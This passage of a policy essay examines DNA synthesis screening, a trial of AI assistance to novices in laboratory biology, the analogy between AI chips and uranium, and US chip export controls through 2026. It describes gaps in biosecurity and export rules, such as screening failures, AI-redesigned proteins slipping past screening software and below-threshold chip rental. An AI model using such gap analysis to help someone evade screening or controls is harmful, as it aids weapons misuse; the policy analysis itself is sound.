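A much larger test suggests that this figure is a poor measure of what screening catches. With the FBI's approval, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of them shipped it. The team received enough to make the virus three times over. The customer used a pseudonym and had no connection with influenza research, so the customer checks failed as well as the sequence checks. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) dates the test to October 2023 and reports that the team also obtained the material for the toxin ricin.

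Esvelt has a stake in the issue because he helped to found SecureDNA, which offers screening software. Still, 36 out of 38 is too lopsided a result to put down to bad luck. The test measured whether suppliers would stop a deceptive buyer who knew how screening worked, and almost none did. It did not measure how often they stop careless or ignorant buyers, and a buyer who receives the DNA does not yet have a virus. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), set out a fuller test for 2024 and 2025, with several kinds of customer and sequences of differing risk. EBRC designed it to examine the customer check, the sequence check and the follow-up, which would help to show where screening fails.

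Better screening software can close some gaps, but it needs upkeep. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI tools could get past the screening programs. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper came out. An advantage of control at an active supplier is that an update applies to every later order.

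### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

American screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for most of its history. The Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023, partly because laboratories could now convert one type of genetic material into another and benchtop DNA synthesizers were becoming common (Federal Register, 2023). Jason Gammack, the head of a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, so a firm that skips it can win the order.

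In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which directed recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on biological research, after which departments were to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The replacement was slow to arrive. At the start of October 2026, less than two weeks before a stricter standard was due to begin, the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised, as Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

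The order produced two policies. The first, in July 2026, restricts high-risk research on pathogens. It covers work that turns a computer design into a dangerous organism but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not cover purely computational research unless a party such as a country of concern is involved. The second, on synthetic DNA and RNA, came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms.

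Under the November policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), while the 2024 framework started at 200. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas the old system relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must verify customers, report orders that raise unresolved concerns, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that approved software has not cleared, with a limited exception for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

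| US measure | Whom it reaches | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Suppliers; since 2023 also customers and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary |
| OSTP framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The November policy replaces it |
| National policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Condition of funding, in phases to October 2027 |
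| Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | All gene synthesis providers | Congress has not passed it |

No federal law yet requires every American supplier to screen every order. A private buyer can still go to a firm that serves only private customers, and that firm has little reason to pay for screening. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a Senate bill that would close this gap by having the Commerce Department require screening of all orders and customers. The House has its own bill. Support for such a law is unusually broad. The signatories of the letter in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include biologists, technologists and former White House officials.

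Critics of the November policy mostly want it to go further. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report that draws on coverage in *Science*, describes several specialists' reactions. Esvelt welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the new rules do not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter organisms without synthesising them from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time.

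The policy also applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026) notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that never sells to the United States would not have this incentive.

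IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* sets realistic goals: for more than 80% of companies to screen, for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for buyers to remain unsure which firms would let an order through. A patient attacker could still get past such a system. It would mainly add risk and delay, so it is better suited to deterrence than to complete prevention.

### What a novice can do with the material

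Someone who obtains the DNA still has to do the laboratory work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. AI models could weaken this barrier by coaching beginners, which is one reason some developers filter biological data out of training. By early 2025, test results suggested that models could do this. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

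Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such scores translate into practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance.

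The tasks modelled the route from a known sequence to a harmless virus. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

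The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the success rate they actually saw without AI, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, accepts in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a precise estimate would need a larger sample.

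Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate reduction in the success rate to somewhat more than a doubling. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, it deserves less weight than the main result.

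The trial is good evidence that the physical step was hard. Only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks, although the researchers gave them a laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A real beginner would have to find a laboratory and materials, and then join the steps together. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work in a team or recruit someone with training. The results also don't apply to the thousands of skilled people who, Esvelt estimates, can already make infectious viruses from synthetic DNA.

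We also cannot infer from the trial what the models of 2026 would do. The participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, so the upper bound of 2.62 applies only to the models and users in the trial.

How quickly the finding goes out of date depends on why the participants failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques as well as read about them. If so, better text answers would help only a little. But a later analysis of the participants' chats by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. A more accurate model could remove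 that obstacle even if it didn't teach manual skills.

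## Whether controlling chips is like controlling uranium

Uranium and pathogens are physical things that governments can control. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the chip, and several researchers want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat fissile material. Girish Sastry and eighteen co-authors make the fullest case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In an appendix, they compare chips with uranium and acknowledge several places where the comparison fails.

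### The case for chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that a regulator who waits until someone puts a model to harmful use would have difficulty stopping it, because a single copy runs on relatively few machines and a thief may run it in a country where the regulator has no power. Restricting algorithms is no easier. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. They therefore look for something a government can control before training begins, and they give four reasons for choosing chips.

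Large numbers of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever has them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. An owner who finds a hacker on the machines can remove the hacker and regain the computing power, but the victim of a file theft cannot make the file secret again. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Finally, their supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

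Sastry and colleagues also rated trained models on these four properties. Chips score high on all four. Models score low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high on concentration, presumably because few developers can make them. These ratings are judgements, and the single rating for excludability does not reflect the large difference between a well-guarded model file and a published one.

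The comparison with uranium rests on similarities in the production process. Miners dig up ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant makes reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them. Nuclear authorities use serial numbers, inspections and remote monitoring to follow material from the mine onwards, and governments could follow chips in a similar way. Nuclear authorities also estimate a state's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Governments could use a count of a state's chips to estimate roughly how quickly it could complete a training run of a given size.

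Haydn Belfield, one of the 2024 paper's lead writers, extended the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that chips may be easier to monitor than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production depend on a single manufacturer.

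That comparison is slightly too favorable to chips, because it compares a whole list of nuclear goods with the steps in the chip supply chain that have the fewest suppliers. Enrichment plants would be a fairer match, though chip production still looks more concentrated than civilian enrichment. But while a dominant manufacturer can refuse future sales, it has much less influence over chips that customers already own.

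Belfield also argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stolen bomb's worth stays usable, whereas a chip falls behind as better ones appear. This makes chip controls more effective against a state that wants to stay at the frontier. It helps much less against someone who wants to run an existing model, because an old chip can still do the calculations it did when it was new.

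### Where the comparison fails

The appendix's most important concession is that chips are where the process happens and data is what they process. A chip is therefore like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. On this reading, the counterpart of highly enriched uranium is the file of weights. Seizing chips can stop someone from making more models, just as seizing centrifuges can stop further enrichment, but it doesn't remove the weights that already exist. Chip controls cover only the equipment, whereas the nuclear regime also controls the product.

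Chips are also not radioactive. Inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium by their radiation, but a crate of AI chips looks like a crate of other electronics. "Detectable" therefore describes a large data centre in operation fairly well, but not chips in transit. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even a data centre's power readings cannot, on their own, distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm.

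Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel for the release of model weights. Someone who obtains a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material, but someone with moderate machine-learning skills who obtains the weights can skip the training run, the step that chip controls make difficult. They conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments need rules in place before dangerous weights become widely available. This is a large concession, because it makes the success of chip controls depend on controlling information as well.

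The appendix does not discuss one problem with quantifiability, which is that AI has no stable equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235. That figure reflects the physics of a chain reaction, so it means much the same today as it did decades ago. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute used to train notable models was doubling about every six months when Sastry and colleagues wrote. At that rate it grows roughly a thousandfold in five years, and a fixed threshold soon covers models far behind the frontier. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European figure to 10²⁶, which would exclude more of the models behind the frontier but also make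 it easier for a dangerous model to fall below the threshold.

The amount of compute used to train a model is also a poor guide to what the model is for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, because a much smaller model of that kind might help to design a weapon. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) reject the idea that national security risks grow in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models. They argue that adversaries can get weaponisable capabilities from systems built for a specific task. If they are right, even a perfect count of large clusters would miss some models that pose national security risks.

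Chips are also harder to account for than uranium in one respect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a chip version of a material balance, in which governments could rule out secret, dangerous development by locating nearly all AI chips and verifying that they were being used for something else. An inspector who finds all the declared uranium in a sealed store has little left to check. But a chip in its declared rack could be used to train anything, so the inspector has to check what it is being used for as well as where it is. The paper also warns that developers may one day use other kinds of chips, which the count would miss.

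### Four targets side by side

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Needs an enrichment plant | Varies: some live in the wild, others exist only in laboratories | Few makers, many existing owners | High while secret, none after publication |
| Detection in transit | Radiation detectors catch some | A vial looks like any medical sample | A crate looks like other electronics | Often no cargo at all |
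| Detection in use | Large plants, open to inspection if the state agrees | An ordinary laboratory may be enough | Large data centres are visible, their work is not | A provider can watch a hosted model, nobody can watch every private copy |
| Excludability | High | High for guarded samples, low for wild strains and published sequences | High for whoever holds the chip | Depends on secrecy |
| Useful measure | Kilograms | Almost none, because samples grow | Number and computing power | Almost none, because one copy is enough |
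| Transfer depletes the stock | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |
| Holder can make more | Only with an enrichment plant | Yes, in a laboratory | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Smallest useful amount | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | A viable trace | No fixed minimum | One complete copy |
| What the holder still needs | A weapon design, engineers and a means of delivery | A laboratory, skill and a means of release | Data, algorithms and staff, or a finished model | Chips to run it, and whatever the intended harm requires |

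Chips resemble uranium in the rows on depletion and making more, which is why the analogy attracts people who want to count and track chips. Weights are closer to pathogens in both rows. Supporters and critics of the analogy often argue about different things, because supporters are thinking of chips and critics are thinking of weights.

### Ten shipments

A calculation shows how much the smallest useful amount matters. Suppose smugglers send ten shipments and the authorities have a 90% chance of seizing each one. Nobody knows the real seizure rate for nuclear smuggling, but 90% is probably too high.

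Let each shipment carry highly enriched uranium containing 5 kg of uranium-235, and let the buyer need 25 kg. At least five shipments must then arrive:

**P(at least 5 of 10 arrive) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 10 ≈ 0.0016**

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k shipments arrive. The buyer succeeds about 0.16% of the time. Now let each shipment be a drive with a complete copy of a model's weights, so that the buyer needs only one:

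**P(at least 1 of 10 arrives) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65**

At the same seizure rate, the buyer of weights is about 400 times as likely to succeed as the buyer of uranium. For the weights buyer's chance to fall to 0.16% as well, the authorities could miss only about one drive in 6,000. The smugglers could also raise the chance to 90% by sending twenty-two drives. The extra twelve copies would cost almost nothing, whereas twelve more uranium shipments would require another 60 kg of uranium-235.

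The calculation assumes that seizures are independent, meaning that one shipment's fate doesn't affect the others. Real seizures are often linked. The *BBC China* carried thousands of centrifuge parts, so a single intelligence lead stopped nearly all of them. In the extreme case, all ten shipments travel together and either all arrive or none do. Both buyers then succeed 10% of the time, which is much better for the uranium buyer and much worse for the buyer of weights. But someone who can copy a file for free can also send the copies by unrelated routes, including the internet, where customs officers don't inspect them.

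The chance is 65% for a viable pathogen sample, as it is for the weights, because the buyer can grow more from any sample that arrives. The buyer still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. If one buyer in ten had both, a figure chosen only for illustration, the overall chance would fall to 6.5%.

Model weights need chips to run on, and the other obstacles depend on the crime. A biological attack would still take laboratory work, while breaking into computers with a model's help may take little more than a network connection.

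Chips fit neither calculation, because they have no fixed minimum quantity. If one shipment in ten arrives on average, the buyer gets a tenth of the computing power. In principle the buyer could train the same model in ten times the time, though a small cluster might lack the memory and would age during the training. That delay would be a good result for the authorities, even though it prevents nothing outright. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe a similar difference in strategic value. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception.

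### The nonproliferation programme and its critics

The most ambitious use of the analogy is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It covers national competitiveness and a plan to deter rival states by threatening sabotage, and it includes a programme to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors such as terrorists. Hatz lists three of the programme's tools: keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands (compute security), protecting model weights, and technical measures against misuse.

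These tools usefully cover different columns and rows of the table, but chip security is weakest against the people the programme most wants to stop. A terrorist group is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, so denying it a huge cluster mostly prevents something it would not have done. It is more likely to steal or download a finished model and run it on a modest number of chips. Protecting the weights would guard against theft, and safeguards on a hosted service would limit some misuse there, but neither would help once a capable developer in any country had published a comparable model. The best argument for the chip controls is that if fewer organisations can train such a model, fewer can publish it or have it stolen.

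The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once high-performing models such as DeepSeek's can run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse, enforce their guardrails or verify their end use, so nuclear-style safeguards no longer suffice. This seems right for models that fit on a private machine, but it is somewhat overstated for the largest models, which still need hardware that few individuals own.

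Klyman and Piliero object that AI has no line between civil and military use. A system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a program that writes business emails can also write disinformation. Enrichment plants can also serve both civil and military purposes, but an inspector can measure the level of enrichment, and a state would have to explain a reading of 90%. No measurement of a weights file would give a similar warning.

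The objection is weaker against controlling chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 only about one chip in 400,000 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a government could control those and leave ordinary computing alone, although it still could not separate harmless AI from dangerous AI. Vetting people who work with pathogens also shows that control is possible even when the line between harmless and dangerous work is blurred. A hosting company can vet its customers in a similar way, but nobody can vet everyone who downloads a model file.

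Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control who has the compute to build advanced models, but they would put more effort into agreements on behaviour. One precedent they cite is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Such agreements can restrain governments that value their reputation or fear retaliation, but they offer little protection against criminal groups, the sort of user that interdiction is supposed to stop when diplomacy cannot.

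Horowitz and Kahn go further, claiming that AI has no excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Their argument relies too heavily on natural scarcity. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin. Bomb material is scarce because enrichment is difficult, and advanced chips are scarce because they too require difficult industrial processes.

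Their better argument is that the scarcity of chips may not last or may stop mattering. Chinese firms have strong incentives to build substitutes. More efficient algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, while the minimum amount of uranium-235 in a bomb has not fallen comparably. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most crimes and many military tasks, controlling the best chips would not prevent those uses.

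Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. She finds in her review that researchers often use nuclear history without claiming that AI closely resembles nuclear technology. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite bold proposals like the Baruch Plan to show that politicians have taken drastic ideas seriously before. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a useful result. The table supports this modest use, since the rows where uranium and weights differ are the most informative.

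But a comparison can be useful to researchers and still be poor evidence that a policy will work. Hatz also included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, so her sample probably leans towards people who find the comparison worthwhile.

The two sides agree more about what chip controls can achieve than their titles suggest. Sastry and colleagues write that compute policy may have more influence on when a capability becomes available, and to whom, than on whether it does. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls provide time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, would focus on "adaptation buffers", the time society has to prepare before a new capability spreads widely. The two sides disagree mainly about how much time there is and what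 governments should do with it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as better software security and DNA screening, because those defences work wherever an attack comes from. They also argue that the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years. This overstates its stability, since it needed repairs after India's test, Iraq's secret programme and Khan's network. But those repairs came years apart, and governments had time to make them because of the underlying physics. On Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, someone who cannot get a frontier model today needs to wait only a few months for a published model that can do the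 same things.

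## What the chip controls of 2022 to 2026 have stopped and missed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the largest attempt so far to control AI through its hardware, and the closest thing to a test of whether chip controls gain time. It is an imperfect test for misuse, because the United States aimed the controls at China's AI developers and military, and hardly at all at criminals or terrorists. The controls have almost certainly made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. Chinese companies have still trained strong models, partly on chips Nvidia designed to fit under the limits and partly on chips they rented abroad. Smuggled chips probably helped too.

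### Who makes the parts

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, and a factory called a foundry makes it. The foundry uses lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon to form the circuits. Another plant then packages the chip with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. The shares below are approximate and date from 2025.

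| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography (extreme ultraviolet, or EUV) | ASML alone | A prototype, but no commercial machine |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced chips; Samsung and Intel | SMIC, several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, with about 60%; Samsung and Micron | CXMT, at least one generation behind |
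| Advanced packaging | TSMC leads; ASE, Amkor and Intel add capacity | Several firms, mostly with less advanced methods |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with more than 60% of computing power sold; Google, Amazon and AMD | Huawei leads, followed by Cambricon and others |

The first three steps have one to three suppliers outside China, all in the United States or friendly countries. Design is less of a chokepoint, since Huawei can design a competitive chip but struggles to get anyone to make it in large numbers.

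The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, therefore makes its best chips on older machines, which require more steps and produce more defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

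Estimates of China's output depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for that year would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to about 2% in 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expected Chinese suppliers to win more than half of China's own AI chip market by 2027. Both could be right, because Chinese suppliers can gain share in a market Nvidia has left while still producing far less than Nvidia does worldwide.

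### From the first limits to the H200

The foreign direct product rule allows the United States to regulate a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes on a Dutch machine. The rule extends US export law to some foreign-made goods if US technology or equipment was used to make them.

The first controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the H100's computing power but had slower links, and sold it legally in China for about seven months in 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap that October by replacing the link-speed limit with tests of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023),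 BIS also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to deter shipment through third parties.

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 was roughly half the new limit of 4,800. The chip was slow for training, but its fast memory made it good at inference, which means running trained models. Because the U.S. limit mattered most for training, Chinese companies could keep buying capable inference hardware until Washington stopped the sales in April 2025.

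Two other gaps were higher up the supply chain. In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM and more chipmaking tools (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). In January 2025, it told foundries and packaging companies to check more carefully whom they were making chips for (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). By then TSMC had made many processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei, which US rules barred it from supplying. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, put the number at more than two million. TSMC said it had not knowingly supplied Huawei since 2020. If the figure is right, these dies may have given Huawei more silicon for AI chips than SMIC could make for it in a year.

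The Biden administration's last major step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, set limits by country and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump also reopened part of the Chinese market. In the summer of 2025 his administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, almost seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. Eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000, just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X.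 The conditions include testing in the United States, checks on the customer, and a cap on sales to China of half the volume sold in the United States.

An open licensing route does not show how many chips reached China. Chinese regulators discouraged large companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and Chinese customs officials held up H200s early in 2026. Beijing's own decisions may therefore explain some of the gap in Chinese computing power since then.

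### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules dealt with where a chip goes and who owns it, but a company can use a chip in another country without taking possession of it. The October 2023 rule barred exporters from shipping advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not expressly cover renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

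On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence just as its parent does, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). That still left rental from an independent data centre unsettled. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released in mid-November, deals with such rental. The rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, companies must obey it during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

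BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, did not write it. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury and Commerce departments had been arguing in public about whether Commerce acted too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese customers.

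The main provision requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case.

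TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

**TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips**

A data centre therefore crosses the new threshold with 758 H100s or H200s, or with 334 of the newer B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low by comparison, although the old figure applied to purchases and the new one to access.

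It is low for a company that wants to train at the frontier. It is not low for everyone else. At 40% of their peak speed, a common rate in large training runs, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the main training run of its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. The rented chips could do that much in a little over four months:

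**3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 127 days**

They would need about thirteen months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. If one copy of a frontier model takes a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues guessed, a customer could run about twenty copies without triggering the licence requirement. The rule restricts large-scale training and large commercial services, but a terrorist group or criminal gang with a downloaded model would probably never need enough chips to require a licence.

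The threshold applies to what all the covered companies together receive from one data centre or from "linked" ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that digitally connected sites can count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Indirect access also counts, so an operator has to consider whether a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company. The requirement can apply to chips that have been in a data centre for years if the operator starts using them to serve covered companies above the threshold.

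Chip exporters have to investigate their customers' customers. An exporter should obtain the data centre's own records of whom it serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence. These checks resemble customer screening in DNA synthesis, except that a data centre serves its customers continuously, so it can notice a change and cut off the service.

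The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the end user, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Department can add countries to this list. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a foreign designer falls outside the controls. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

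The text covers only data centres abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in the United States, as National Law Review points out. It also exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

### Whether BIS has the power

BIS may lack the legal authority for part of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods, software and technology. For years BIS told cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer none of those things. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. If BIS claims it already had this power, opponents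 can cite its support for the bill as evidence that it did not.

The licence requirement for new sales seems fairly safe in court, because BIS can attach conditions about final use when a chip leaves the United States, as it has long done for other goods. The requirement is weaker for a chip already in a Malaysian data centre, because BIS treats a change in the chip's use as a "transfer" even though its location and owner stay the same. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that this licence would lift.

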